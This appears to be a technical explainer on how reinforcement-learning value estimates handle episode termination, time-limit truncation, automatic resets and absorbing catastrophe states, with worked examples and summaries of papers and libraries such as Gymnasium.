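# Termination, truncation and absorbing catastrophe states in episodic value estimation

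## How the end of an episode enters a value estimate

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a simulator, a workshop or a computer terminal. After each action it receives a number, called the reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Training usually runs in episodes. In each episode, the agent begins in a starting state and acts until recording stops. Software, a person or the agent itself then resets the environment to a starting state for the next episode.

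Dividing experience into episodes makes catastrophes hard to learn from. A catastrophe here is an event after which the agent can no longer recover the reward it could otherwise have earned. Most of the harm is this lost future reward. If recording stops when the damage occurs, the data don't show the loss, and the value estimate depends on an assumption about what would have happened next. That assumption is often set in a single line of code, and it can make the same catastrophe look ruinous or profitable. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026), a paper on robot navigation, describes the handling of episode ends as far less studied than the design of policies or rewards.

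### States, rewards and returns

The standard vocabulary comes from chapter 3, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, of Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). At each time step, the agent observes a state, which ideally includes everything about the past that still matters for the future, and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward and enters a new state. A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which assigns a probability to each available action in every state.

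What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

return = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a delay of a hundred steps reduces a reward to about 37% of its original value. Discounting also keeps the sum of an endless series of rewards finite. A reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99.

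The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from it under its current policy. The learner does not know this value, so it works with an estimate that it improves from experience. The part of the system that produces these estimates is called the critic, and is now usually a neural network. One way to train a critic is to wait until the episode is over and add up the rewards received. The more common way is bootstrapping, which takes the reward just received and uses the critic's estimate of the next state in place of everything after it. Adding up the recorded rewards does not avoid the problem of missing future rewards, because it counts everything after the recording stops as zero.

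### The end flag

A bootstrapping learner moves its estimate for a state toward a target. In its simplest, one-step form the target is

y = r + γ(1 − d)V(s′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the state the agent landed in, V(s′) is the critic's estimate for that state, and d is the end flag. On an ordinary step d is 0 and the target is r + γV(s′). When d is 1 the whole second term vanishes and the target is r alone. The environment has to send the flag along with each step because, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey that shares the textbook's title, points out, an agent learning as it goes does not usually know which states are terminal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a forgotten flag as the most common bug in code that computes returns. The program runs without complaint, and the critic learns what the book calls "fake continuation values" for time after the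 end.

The textbook sets the value after termination to zero because ending an episode is equivalent to entering an absorbing state, one that leads only to itself whatever the agent does, where every reward is 0. For example, suppose a task gives rewards of 1, 1, 1 and then either ends or moves the agent into such a state. The return is 3 in both cases without discounting, or about 2.97 with γ = 0.99, so a learner couldn't tell the two cases apart by their returns. More generally, an absorbing state that gives reward r_A on every step has value r_A/(1 − γ), which is zero when r_A = 0. *LS-IQ* (2023), a method for learning from demonstrations, uses this formula directly in its targets.

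So d = 1 amounts to a claim about the world: from here on, nothing more to gain and nothing more to lose.

The end of an episode rules out future reward only in some cases. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the software library that connects much research code to its environments. The library separates two signals that an older version combined. Termination is an end that is part of the task, such as success or failure, and future reward after it counts as zero. Truncation is an end imposed from outside the task, typically by a time limit. The agent could have continued to collect reward, so the learner should use the critic's estimate of the final state. In the formula, d is 1 for termination and 0 for truncation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this distinction the most consequential implementation detail in the field, because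 wrongly setting future reward to zero corrupts the estimates of all the states leading up to that point.

The designer decides whether to label an ending a termination or a truncation, and some borderline cases are close to catastrophes. *Handling Time Limits*, a guide from the Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, gives a robot falling down as an example of termination and a robot going out of bounds as an example of truncation. Truncation is reasonable if the boundary is a painted line on the laboratory floor. If it is the edge of a table, the robot's future rewards are the same as after a fall, but the truncation label makes the learner estimate them as though the robot were still standing there. Time limits can also be either. A time limit that is part of the task counts as a termination, and the agent then needs to observe how much time it has left.

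Many training systems look further ahead than one step, which can introduce another error. The widely used method of generalized advantage estimation computes the difference between the one-step target and the current estimate at each step. It then works backwards through the recording, adding to each step's difference a scaled-down copy of the running total from the step after it. At the boundary between two episodes, data from the next episode can enter the calculation through V(s′) or through the running total. *rl-triton* (Zehnder, 2026), a library of graphics-processor code for such sums, cuts the running total at every episode end, whether termination or truncation. V(s′) is zero after a termination, but after a truncation the calling program has to supply it, because the next value in memory belongs to the next episode.

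### What can stand after the last step

A learner can value what follows the last recorded step at zero, at the estimated value of the final state, or at the value of the next episode's starting state.

This usually happens by accident. To save time, training software runs many copies of an environment side by side and resets each copy as soon as its episode ends. In one common arrangement, which *Deep Dive* (Towers, 2025) calls Same-Step mode, the call that ends an episode also resets the environment. It returns the first observation of the new episode as the "next observation" and stores the true final observation in a separate field. TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement-learning library, documents the same behaviour for environments that reset themselves. After a termination this is harmless, because d = 1 removes the next observation's value from the estimate. After a truncation, a program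 that passes the next observation to the critic gets the value of a fresh start. The remedy, described in *The Value of Autoresetting* on the blog pseudo-rnd-thoughts, is to pass the stored final observation to the critic instead.

Other authors deliberately make the restart part of the task. *Deep SPI* (2025), on improving a policy safely with a learned model of the environment, defines an episodic process as one with a special reset state that gives zero reward and always leads back to the initial state. In the textbook's example, a can-collecting robot that runs its battery flat receives a penalty of 3, is rescued, and continues with a full battery. The designer chooses that penalty, and it is correct if it matches the real cost of a rescue. Frequent resets can also be kept out of the values entirely. In *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026),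 the experimenters sent the agent back to the start at random times. In the one task where they trained from stored steps, they computed the targets from the step the agent would have taken without the reset.

### A wrecked machine

An invented example shows how much the choice affects a value estimate. A machine produces a reward of 1 per step for as long as it works, and γ is 0.99, so a working machine has a value of 100. On any step, the agent can also take a shortcut that gives a one-time reward of 4 but permanently wrecks the machine, which then produces no reward.

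The safe action gives a reward of 1 and leaves the machine working, so its target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. The target for the shortcut depends on the value the learner assigns to the state after the wreck.

| Placed after the wreck | Target for the shortcut | Target for the safe action | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (termination) | 4 | 100 | Safe action |
| Value of the final state, if the critic has learned that a wreck is worth 0 | 4 + 0.99 × 0 = 4 | 100 | Safe action |
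| Value of the final state, if the critic still assigns 100 to the wreck | 4 + 0.99 × 100 = 103 | 100 | Shortcut |
| Value of the next episode's starting state | 4 + 0.99 × 100 = 103 | 100 | Shortcut |

This task has no explicit penalty for wrecking the machine. If the value after a wreck is set to zero, the learner still loses 99, the discounted value of the machine it no longer has. If that value is instead set to the value of a fresh start, the learner loses nothing by the wreck, and any shortcut with a reward above 1 is worth taking. The shortcut's estimated value starts at 103 and rises as the policy changes. Once the policy always takes the shortcut, the value of the starting state must equal 4 plus 0.99 times itself, which gives 400. The agent then wrecks a machine at every step and estimates its future return at four times that of an agent that runs the machine normally.

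The estimate of 400 is exactly right if the factory delivers a free machine after every wreck, but it is wrong if the machine stays wrecked, as it normally would where people intend to use the policy.

A termination flag does not protect the machine in every case either. Suppose the task ends in three steps, with no value afterwards. Without discounting, three steps of work earn 3 and taking the shortcut immediately earns 4. Two steps of work followed by the shortcut earn 6, so an agent that knows how much time is left does best to wreck the machine on the last step, however long the task. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) give a similar two-state problem in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*. The agent can stay put for no reward, or jump for a reward of 1 into a trap that gives a reward of -1 on every later step. The best policy is to jump just before time runs out. They also note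 that agents may learn riskier actions as a deadline approaches. Towers and colleagues make the same point with a race. If the task terminates after the last lap, a car is not penalised for being on course to crash just past the finish line.

This behaviour is correct if the deadline is real. If the three-step limit was only there to make training convenient, the learner should treat it as a truncation. Three steps of work are then worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 + 0.9703 × 100 = 100, and the shortcut is again worth 4.

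The sign of the rewards also matters. Designers often give a reward of −1 per step when they want a task finished quickly. With a discount factor of 0.99, continuing forever is then worth −100. Ending the episode immediately is worth at least −1, because the value after termination is zero, so an immediate crash that counts as a termination gives a higher return than continuing forever.

The sign of the rewards matters here because the end flag fixes the value of the wreck at zero. In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward shifts every value by c/(1 − γ) and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged, which the textbook asks its readers to prove. Subtracting 2 from every reward in the machine example lowers the value of working from 100 to −100. If the learner treats the wreck as a state where time goes on, the wreck's value drops from 0 to −200, and the safe action keeps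 its lead of 96. With the end flag, the wreck's value stays at zero, so the shortcut is worth 2 + 0 and the learner prefers it to working, which is worth −100.

Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward*, measured the effect on simulated robots. One task was to balance a double pendulum, with offsets added to the reward to make it always positive in one version and always negative in the other. When the value after every episode end was set to zero, one learning algorithm reached an average score of 8,662 on the positive version and 35.5 on the negative one. A second algorithm scored 5,501 and 35.6. These runs also used zero after time limits, so they test somewhat more than the handling of falls, although a policy that scores 35 on this task rarely reaches a time limit.

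### A final state that no recorded step leaves

The two middle rows of the table differ only in the value the critic assigns to the wreck, and the usual advice about truncation assumes that this value is sound. After an ordinary time limit it usually is, because the agent has passed through similar states in other episodes and the recordings show what came next. But if the software marks a wreck as a truncation and recording stops whenever the machine breaks, the recordings contain steps into the wreck and none out of it. The learner corrects its estimate for a state using steps that begin in that state, so it has no data for correcting the wreck's value.

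Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, analysed how such gaps affect an agent that learns from a fixed store of recorded steps. They proved that, when the agent keeps its estimates in a table, it learns the correct values for a substitute world. In that world, recorded actions have their recorded outcomes, and any unrecorded action ends the task at once and gives a reward equal to its initial value in the table. *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) still uses the same construction. The machine's estimate for the wreck therefore never changes from its initial value. If the table began at 0, the answer is right by luck, but if it began at 100, the shortcut is valued at 103 however long training continues.

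A neural network has to estimate the wreck's value from what it has learned about states that look similar, because it has no separate entry for the wreck. Fujimoto and colleagues warn that without nearby data this estimate may be arbitrarily bad. A machine one step after breaking may look almost exactly as it did one step before, except for one needle at zero, in which case the network will probably put the wreck's value near 100. If the estimate for working machines rises because the shortcut looks good, the estimate for the wreck can rise with it, making the error worse.

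An agent that gathers its own data can normally correct an overestimate of an unfamiliar state's value. As Fujimoto and colleagues explain, the overestimate draws the policy toward that state, the agent collects data there, and the data bring the estimate down. This correction fails when a wreck is treated as a truncation. The overestimate still draws the agent to the wreck, but each episode ends on arrival, so however long training lasts, the agent never collects the data from that state that would lower the estimate.

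Kobayashi tested a similar condition in some runs, where the software ignored episode ends and used the critic's estimate of the final state, whether or not the pendulum had fallen. On the version of the task with positive rewards, one algorithm did well, scoring 9,357 points. The other scored 1,031, compared with 5,501 when the value after the end was set to zero. An uncorrected estimate can happen to be harmless, but the designer has no good way of knowing in advance. Kobayashi proposed subtracting a safety margin from the final state's estimated value, with a larger margin when the estimates around the end have not settled. This method scored between 5,976 and 9,358 across both algorithms, both signs of reward and two simulators.

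A routine software test also fails to catch a wreck that isn't flagged as terminal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* provides a short test that the target equals the reward alone wherever the flag marks a terminal state. The mislabeled wreck passes because the test checks only steps flagged as terminal.

The simplest fix is to keep recording after the wreck. Pardo and colleagues write the value of a state as the rewards recorded up to the cut plus the value of the last state, discounted by the number of steps in between. Suppose the recording continues for n steps inside the wreck, each with zero reward, and the critic still assigns 100 to the wreck at the end. The target for the shortcut is then 4 + 0.99ⁿ⁺¹ × 100, which is 103 with no extra steps, 99.1 with four, and 40.2 with a hundred. Four steps are enough to bring the shortcut below the safe action here only because it was just 3 points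 ahead.

Repeated updates move the wreck's estimated value toward zero. A recorded step from the wreck to itself, with reward zero, sets the target at 0.99 times the current estimate, and zero is the only number equal to 0.99 times itself. A learner that moves a tenth of the way to its target each time needs about 693 of these updates to halve the error. This is slow, but the learner can reuse the same few recorded steps for all of them.

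However, those steps have to represent the wreck accurately. If the simulator keeps paying a bonus for every step in which the program is running, the critic will learn that a wreck earns reward. If the agent's observation includes a clock, each moment in the wreck is a new state and the last one again has no recorded step out of it, so the learner depends on its network to generalize across these states. The library's other resetting arrangement, Next-Step mode, causes a subtler problem because it delays the reset until the following call. The recording then contains a row that begins with the old episode's final observation and ends with the new episode's first. Towers tells programmers to leave such rows out of training. If a learner keeps one, the only recorded step out of the wreck leads to a new machine, and with zero reward on that row the wreck is valued at 0.99 × 100 = 99.

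Learning the value of an absorbing state from its own estimate can also be unstable. *RAPID* (2025), on fast drone flight, reports that this problem is frequent in tasks where the drone often reaches goals or collides. The alternative is to set the value directly to r_A/(1 − γ), where r_A is the reward per step in the absorbing state. For a catastrophe state with zero reward, this is equivalent to setting d = 1. This method requires someone to identify the catastrophe states in advance, whereas recording for longer also works for states nobody identified.

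## Time limits in simulated control tasks

The simulator stops after a fixed number of steps, whatever has happened, so a simulated robot rarely stays wrecked for long. *Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) gives 1,000 steps as the default for the walking tasks in two common physics simulators, PyBullet and MuJoCo. Some of these tasks also end when the robot falls. For years, much training code treated both endings alike and assigned zero value to everything after them. Pardo and colleagues argued against this in an analysis they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2018.

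### One clock, two tasks

The right value target depends on whether the time limit is part of the task, as in a contest to cover the most ground in 300 steps, or only a training convenience. A designer who wants a robot to keep walking after step 1,000 may still cut episodes short, because frequent resets expose the learner to a wider range of situations.

If the deadline is real, the one-step target is

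y = r at every ending, including the time limit

y = r + γV(s′, T − t − 1) otherwise

where T is the length of the episode, t is the number of steps already taken, and T − t − 1 is the time left after the current step. The critic now takes the remaining time as an input. Pardo and colleagues call this time-awareness. Without it, two situations that differ only in the clock look the same to the learner. It gets a target of r on some visits and r + γV(s′) on others, and settles on an average that is wrong for both. The average even depends on how the agent behaves. An agent that sits in its starting state for a whole episode finds that the episode ends there on one step in T, while an agent that always leaves at once never sees it end there.

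If the time limit is only a convenience, the learner treats it as a truncation. The target at the limit is then y = r + γV(s′), as on an ordinary step, and the critic doesn't need the remaining time as an input. Pardo and colleagues call this partial-episode bootstrapping.

### The Last Moment problem

The two rules lead to opposite choices in the two-state task described earlier, which Pardo and colleagues call the Last Moment problem. In state A, the agent can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It cannot leave B, where it receives a reward of −1 per step.

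With a real deadline, we can find the best policy by working backwards. With one step left, jumping earns 1 and staying earns 0. With two steps left and γ = 0.99, jumping earns 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, while staying and then jumping earns 0.99. With three steps left, jumping immediately earns −0.97. The best policy is therefore to stay until the final step and then jump into the trap, because the episode ends before the agent receives any penalty.

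An agent that can't observe the time can't carry out this plan. Pardo and colleagues conclude that its best choice is to stay in A, which is true for episodes of three or more steps. With exactly two steps, however, jumping with probability 0.5 earns 0.25 on average, without discounting.

Now suppose the deadline is a convenience and the learner bootstraps at the limit. The value of B has to satisfy V(B) = −1 + γV(B), which gives −1/(1 − γ), or −100 at γ = 0.99. The jump is then worth

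1 − γ/(1 − γ) = 1 − 99 = −98

on every step, including the last. Staying is worth 0, so the agent never jumps.

This only works if the critic has learned that B is worth −100, and it can learn that only from steps that begin in B. Suppose a new agent is trained on recordings of an agent that has mastered the real-deadline version. Every recorded episode ends with a jump on the final step, so the data contain many steps into B but none that begin there. If the table of estimates starts at zero, B's estimate stays at zero, and the target for the jump is 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 1. Bootstrapping at the limit then gives the same target as treating the limit as terminal, and the new agent learns to jump.

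One early jump supplies the missing step. If the learner replaces its estimate with the full target each time, the first update sets V(B) to −1 and the jump is still worth 0.01. The second sets V(B) to −1.99 and the jump's value drops to −0.97, below that of staying. Because the reward for jumping is small, the learner prefers to stay long before its estimate of V(B) is accurate. Even after a hundred updates, V(B) has reached only about −63. If the reward for jumping were 50, the learner would need about 70 updates before it preferred to stay.

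An agent that collects its own data and can't see the clock will usually make the early jumps, because if it prefers to jump, it does so on the first step. The danger is greater when the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings, or when it sees the clock and has learned to jump only at the end. Pardo and colleagues say that their method depends on reliable predictions, and therefore on enough exploration. Where episodes are too short to reach every state from a fixed start, they recommend randomizing the starting states, which here would mean starting some episodes inside the trap.

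### What permanent damage costs near a deadline

The same calculation applies to any permanent damage that reduces the agent's reward by 1 per step. If the learner treats the deadline as terminal and n steps remain, the discounted loss is (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ). The figures below are calculated for γ = 0.99 and are not experimental results.

| Steps left when the damage happens | Price of losing 1 per step |
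|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 9.6 |
| 50 | 39.5 |
| 100 | 63.4 |
| 300 | 95.1 |
| No deadline | 100 |

With ten steps left, an agent that observes the remaining time will accept permanent damage in exchange for any one-off gain above 9.6, which is less than a tenth of the reward lost to the damage if the task continues past the time limit.

A critic that doesn't observe time can't vary its estimate of the penalty for damage with the time remaining, but the estimate is still wrong. If an agent spends whole episodes in the damaged state, one step in T appears to be terminal, and the critic estimates the penalty as 1/(1 − γ(1 − 1/T)). With γ = 0.99, that is about 91 for episodes of 1,000 steps and 67 for episodes of 200. The estimated penalty for breaking the robot therefore depends on the episode length, which somebody may have chosen to suit the simulator.

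Pardo and colleagues built a driving task, Queue of Cars, in which the right amount of risk depends on the time left. The agent sits behind a slow line of traffic, nine slots from its exit, and earns a reward of 1 only if it gets there. Staying in line moves the car forward with a probability of 50%. Overtaking moves it forward with a probability of 80%, but carries a 10% chance of a collision that ends the episode. Suppose one slot remains, and assume that the other 10% leaves the car where it was. On the last step, the agent should overtake, because overtaking succeeds 80% of the time and waiting 50%. With two steps left, it should wait first and overtake only if necessary, which succeeds 90% of the time, against 88% for overtaking on both steps. A crash is equally likely each time the agent overtakes, but a crash on the first of the two steps also rules out a second try.

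Agents were trained on this task with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm. The agent with a clock learned to take more or less risk depending on the time and distance left. Standard PPO agents learned poorer strategies, which varied with the random seed.

### From a gridworld to a hopping robot

A second small task, the Two-Goal Gridworld, illustrates both rules and the common mistake. Reaching the goal in one corner gives a reward of 50, and reaching the goal in the opposite corner gives 20. Each move gives a reward of −1, and standing still gives 0. An episode starts in a random cell and ends at a goal or after three steps. Pardo and colleagues used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a separate estimate for every action in every cell. They set γ = 0.99 and had the agent act at random during training.

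The agent that could observe the time remaining learned to go to the nearest goal if it had time and otherwise to stand still, while the agent that couldn't always set off for the nearest goal. For the second agent, a cell next to the large goal is worth 49. In cells further away, the time limit ends a third of the visits, so the learned value is −1 plus two thirds of 0.99 times the value of the best neighbouring cell. This gives 31.3 two moves from the large goal, 19.7 at three moves and 12.0 at four. Episodes last only three steps, so the correct value four moves away is 0 unless the smaller goal is within reach. When the researchers bootstrapped at the limit instead, the value four moves away rose to 44.6 and the agent always went for the larger goal, which is the right policy if episodes don't end after three steps.

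So the time-blind learner is too optimistic for one task and too pessimistic for the other, with the same numbers.

Pardo and colleagues ran their larger tests on simulated robots, comparing PPO with and without the remaining time among its observations on 19 control tasks, with ten random seeds each. Including the remaining time made learning better and more stable overall. At γ = 0.99, PPO without it often did as well early on and then levelled off. Pardo and colleagues explain that a poor agent usually falls over before the time limit, but as it improves it reaches the limit more often, and states that look alike start to produce different returns. With γ = 1, training without the remaining time often diverged.

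In the Hopper task, a one-legged robot earns reward for moving forward. In episodes of 300 steps, the agent with a clock learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward just before time ran out, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". As in the Last Moment problem, the agent gains a little at the end and avoids the consequences, because the robot would fall only after the last recorded step. The dive is therefore a good strategy only if the task really ends at step 300.

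The researchers then trained Hopper for the other task, moving forward indefinitely, by bootstrapping at the limit, and tested it in episodes of up to a million steps. According to the paper's introduction, the robot trained in episodes of only 200 steps and then hopped for at least a million steps, or two hours. The paper's account of the experiment gives the training limit as 300 steps. Either way, the robot kept going thousands of times longer than any training episode. Standard PPO did significantly worse, whether it trained with the short limit or the default of 1,000 steps. The pattern was the same for the two-legged Walker2D.

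A third test had no falls and no natural end. A ball had to push a cube to a target, and each time it did, a new target appeared. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target, and test episodes lasted 1,000. Bootstrapping again performed much better. This is useful evidence because the time limit was the only thing the learner could treat incorrectly.

### Old time-outs in the replay buffer

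Many learners store past steps in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. Earlier work by Zhang and Sutton had found that a large buffer can badly harm learning. Pardo and colleagues reproduced one of their experiments, a gridworld with a fixed start and goal, a cost of 1 per step and a limit of 200 steps. The agent used tabular Q-learning with estimates that began at zero, took 10% of its actions at random, and ran with 30 seeds. (The text gives no discounting, while the caption gives γ = 0.99.)

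Performance fell quickly as the buffer grew. When the researchers bootstrapped at the time limit, learning became much faster and buffer size made almost no difference. Their explanation is that the agent runs out of time in different places as it improves, so old steps become misleading. The negative rewards probably make this worse. With a reward of −1 per step, a time-out scored as termination has a target of −1, the same as reaching the goal. A large buffer keeps many such steps from when the agent was still running out of time.

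Two years later, Reda and colleagues checked the bootstrapping result with a different algorithm, TD3, which also uses a replay buffer. They ran each experiment ten times on PyBullet's walking tasks and found significant improvements. The largest were for the four-legged Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the time limit most readily. HalfCheetah has no rule that ends an episode after a fall, so all its episodes end at the time limit.

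The same paper shows that the effect of correct termination depends on the reward the designer chose. In Walker2D, the robot gets a survival bonus on every step until it falls, and a fall ends the episode with a value of zero. At a discount factor of 0.99, a fall therefore loses future bonuses worth 100 times the bonus per step. The researchers trained policies with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 and scored them without any bonus. A bonus of 1 did far better than the others. With no bonus, learning tended to get stuck on falling forward. With a bonus of 5, falling meant losing 500 in future reward, which was enough to make the robot balance in place and never take a step.

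Designers could also drop the limit, an option Pardo and colleagues mention while noting that short episodes are often more efficient. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) tested this with soft actor-critic (SAC), another algorithm that reuses stored steps. Performance dropped without the resets. Normalizing the layers of the critic network and adjusting the policy's randomness according to performance restored it. These changes also worked on further simulated tasks and on a real robot that works from camera images. A learner can therefore do without the time limit if the designer replaces the variety that resets provided.

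### One flag for two endings

Much code got this simple rule wrong, partly because of the design of OpenAI Gym, the library that connected most research code to its simulators. After each step, Gym returned an observation, a reward, a flag called "done" and a dictionary of extra information. The flag meant only that the environment needed a reset. An entry in the dictionary recorded whether a time limit was the cause, but according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, the documentation didn't cover the issue and most users were unaware of it. They used "done" as the end flag d in the target, so their code treated every time limit as a termination.

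Gym's *0.25.0 Release notes* state that most implementations of deep reinforcement learning were incorrect. On 21 July 2022 the developers checked the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial". DQN is one of the best-known algorithms in the field, and only one of the four tutorials, from TensorFlow Agents, handled termination and truncation correctly. Google had noticed the problem and designed its own interface, which returns a discount factor on each step instead of "done".

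Gym 0.25 introduced separate flags for termination and truncation, which were off by default. Version 0.26 made them the default, according to Gym's *Release notes for v0.26.0*, dated 6 September 2022. Gymnasium, the maintained successor to Gym, has used them in every version.

The developers could have made "done" a special true-or-false value that also carried the reason for the ending, or copied Google's discount factor. Both options were less disruptive, but they rejected the special value because old programs would have kept running without an error and without using the new information. The discount factor had a similar drawback, and it would also have put part of the learning method into a library meant only to describe environments. Returning five items instead of four broke old programs, so somebody had to look at them. This was probably the best option for users, because the mistake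 it addressed produces no error message.

Even with separate flags for termination and truncation, the designer must choose which one to set, and the official definitions differ slightly on cases like the robot at the edge of a table. Towers and colleagues define termination as any ending that depends on the state, so the value after the fall is zero. The Farama Foundation counts leaving a permitted area as truncation because it considers the boundary a physical restriction, not part of the task.

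The single flag is still in use. Zehnder reports that version 3.0 of PufferLib, a fast training library, has one "dones" flag and no way to supply a value after a truncation.

### A next state from the wrong episode

Even when termination and truncation are flagged correctly, the value target can be wrong if the critic evaluates the wrong state. After a time limit, the automatic resets described earlier can replace the episode's final state with the first state of the next episode, and the learner then uses the value of that first state in the target.

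For a catastrophe, the automatic-reset error can be worse than wrongly setting the subsequent value to zero. If Hopper is in the middle of its dive at step 300, the terminal rule credits the dive with a little extra distance and nothing afterwards. The automatic-reset error also adds the full value of standing upright at the start.

According to the documentation for PyTorch's reinforcement-learning library, Gym versions before 0.22 did not return the final observation when they reset automatically. The library puts a missing-value marker in its place.

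Robot training in 2026 still needs a deliberate repair. Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, trained legged robots with SAC in IsaacLab, a simulator that runs thousands of robots at once. They used 8,192 copies. By default the simulator gives the learner the state after the reset, so they modified it to provide the state before the reset as well. Their program stores the earlier state whenever an episode ends on time, and computes

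y = r + γ(b + 1 − d)V(s̃)

Here s̃ is the corrected next state, and b is 1 at a time limit. Unlike the flag in the Gymnasium rule, d is 1 whenever an episode ends. The bracketed term is 1 on ordinary steps and at time limits, and 0 after a fall.

They store the state itself instead of its estimated value because SAC may train on the same step many times over a long period. A value computed when the robot reached the time limit would become outdated as the critic improved, and it would reflect the actions of an old policy. PPO trains on its data immediately and then discards them, so it can use a value computed at the time. The correction, combined with changes to exploration and to how far ahead the targets extend, let SAC match PPO across their tasks, but that result doesn't isolate the effect of the time limit.

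If a robot falls on the same step that time runs out, and the simulator raises both flags, then b and d are both 1. The bracket in the SAC formula is then 1, so the learner values the fallen robot with the critic's estimate. Gymnasium's recommended code multiplies by one minus the termination flag, which gives zero whether or not the time limit arrives on the same step. A program that uses the SAC formula needs to keep b at 0 after a fall.

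Zehnder's library, rl-triton, leaves the value after a truncation to the calling program. It also treats the end of a block of steps as separate from both termination and truncation. Training software collects steps in blocks of fixed length, and a block can fill up while the robot is still walking. The learner then needs the value of the next state, as it does after a truncation, even though the episode has not ended.

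Zehnder warns that errors in these calculations tend to produce finite, plausible numbers, so a test that only looks for infinities or missing values won't find them. The library's own tests compare every result with a slow, independent calculation, but they can't detect whether the caller has supplied the value of the wrong state. If the caller passes in the value of a new episode's starting state, the result will be wrong even though the library's calculation is correct.

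### Recording past the limit

All of these repairs rely on the critic's estimate at the cut. If a critic has never seen what follows a wreck, storing the right observation won't tell it. Two methods from 2026 try to recover the missing part of the return from data instead. (Language-model training has a similar problem with answers cut off at a token limit.)

Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization*, let the simulator run on past its normal limit. They wanted to train a critic before reinforcement learning began, using the actual returns of a policy that imitates an expert. A return that stops at step T leaves out everything afterwards. If no reward is larger than r_max in size, the rewards more than m steps past the limit can add at most r_max γᵐ/(1 − γ) to the return from step T. Setting this bound equal to a tolerance τ gives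 the number of extra steps:

m = ln(τ(1 − γ)/r_max) / ln γ

With γ = 0.99, rewards of at most 1 and a tolerance of 1, the simulator has to run for 459 more steps. The return then includes 99 of the 100 units of discounted reward lost to damage on the last normal step, without relying on the critic's estimate. The number of extra steps rises steeply as γ approaches 1, reaching about 6,900 at γ = 0.999 for the same tolerance.

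Across the 15 simulated tasks, the longer limit reduced the total simulator steps needed to reach the target performance by 10.4%, compared with the same method without the longer limit. This result measures how fast the method learns, not how it values damaged states. To estimate the value of a damaged state, the method needs a simulator that keeps running after the damage, because the longer limit adds no steps if a fall still terminates the episode.

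### Time-outs scored as failures

Most data from robot arms comes from recordings that have already stopped and can't be extended. In *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation*, Wang, Bowden and colleagues (2026) start from episodes labelled only as success or time-out. An arm that drops a bowl, picks it up again and runs out of time on the way to the plate has not failed in the same sense as one that has lost the bowl for good. Conventional scoring counts both as failures, which makes the policy look worse than it is, an error they call truncation bias.

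Values run from −1 at success to 1 for a state from which success never comes, and a state k steps before success has a value of 1 − 2γᵏ. The method first computes values for the states in successful episodes. It then goes through all the episodes again. Where a state in a timed-out episode resembles one from a successful episode, it keeps the better of the two estimates and passes any improvement back to the earlier states. A timed-out episode keeps its failing score only if none of its states resembles one from a successful episode.

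The experiments used three tasks, and half of the episodes in each ended in success. In the first, a large vision-language-action model moved a bowl onto a plate in simulation, with 200 training episodes and a limit of 250 steps. In the second, a smaller policy fitted a square nut onto a peg, with 200 episodes and a limit of 200 steps. In the third, a person remotely controlled a real arm to fold a towel, with 150 episodes and a limit of 300 steps. The first measure was how often the estimates correctly predicted success within the time it actually took. On this measure, the new method beat every alternative on all three tasks, and on the towel task it scored more than twice as high as the runner-up. The second measure was how well the methods recognized states in episodes that never succeeded, and here the new method was consistently the worst, though by a small margin.

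The weakness matters most for irreversible events. The square-nut policy had never learned to recover from a drop, so it could not succeed after one. Images from successful and timed-out episodes often looked the same until the slip, and all the methods predicted success much less accurately on this task than on the bowl task. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can be too optimistic when states look alike.

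For example, suppose a state is ten steps from success, and half of all runs from there drop the nut for good. A successful run gives the state a value of 1 − 2 × 0.99¹⁰ = −0.81, and a drop gives it 1. The average is about 0.10, which corresponds to success in 79 steps. The two-stage method, however, has already assigned −0.81 to the state because it appears in successful episodes. When the nut drops, the method keeps the lower of −0.81 and 1, so even the failed run gives a value of −0.79. The combined estimate is −0.80, or success in about 10 steps, so the even chance of losing the nut has almost no effect on it.

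This optimism was mostly justified for the towel, because the operator could nearly always try again. With the nut, the same correction can remove the penalty for a real catastrophe along with the false penalty for reaching the time limit. The labels don't distinguish the two cases, because an arm that has lost its nut and an arm that needs ten more seconds are both recorded as time-outs.

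## Unsafe states with a terminal penalty

Designers can easily define some accidents in advance, such as a fallen robot or a car on the wrong side of the road. The program can then recognise these states and assign them a value directly. If a value of zero isn't enough to deter the agent, the designer can add a terminal penalty.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) worked out how large this penalty has to be. They modify the task so that an unsafe state is absorbing and gives a reward of −C on every step. Its value is therefore −C/(1 − γ), or −100C at γ = 0.99. With C = 0, entering the state is equivalent to ordinary termination.

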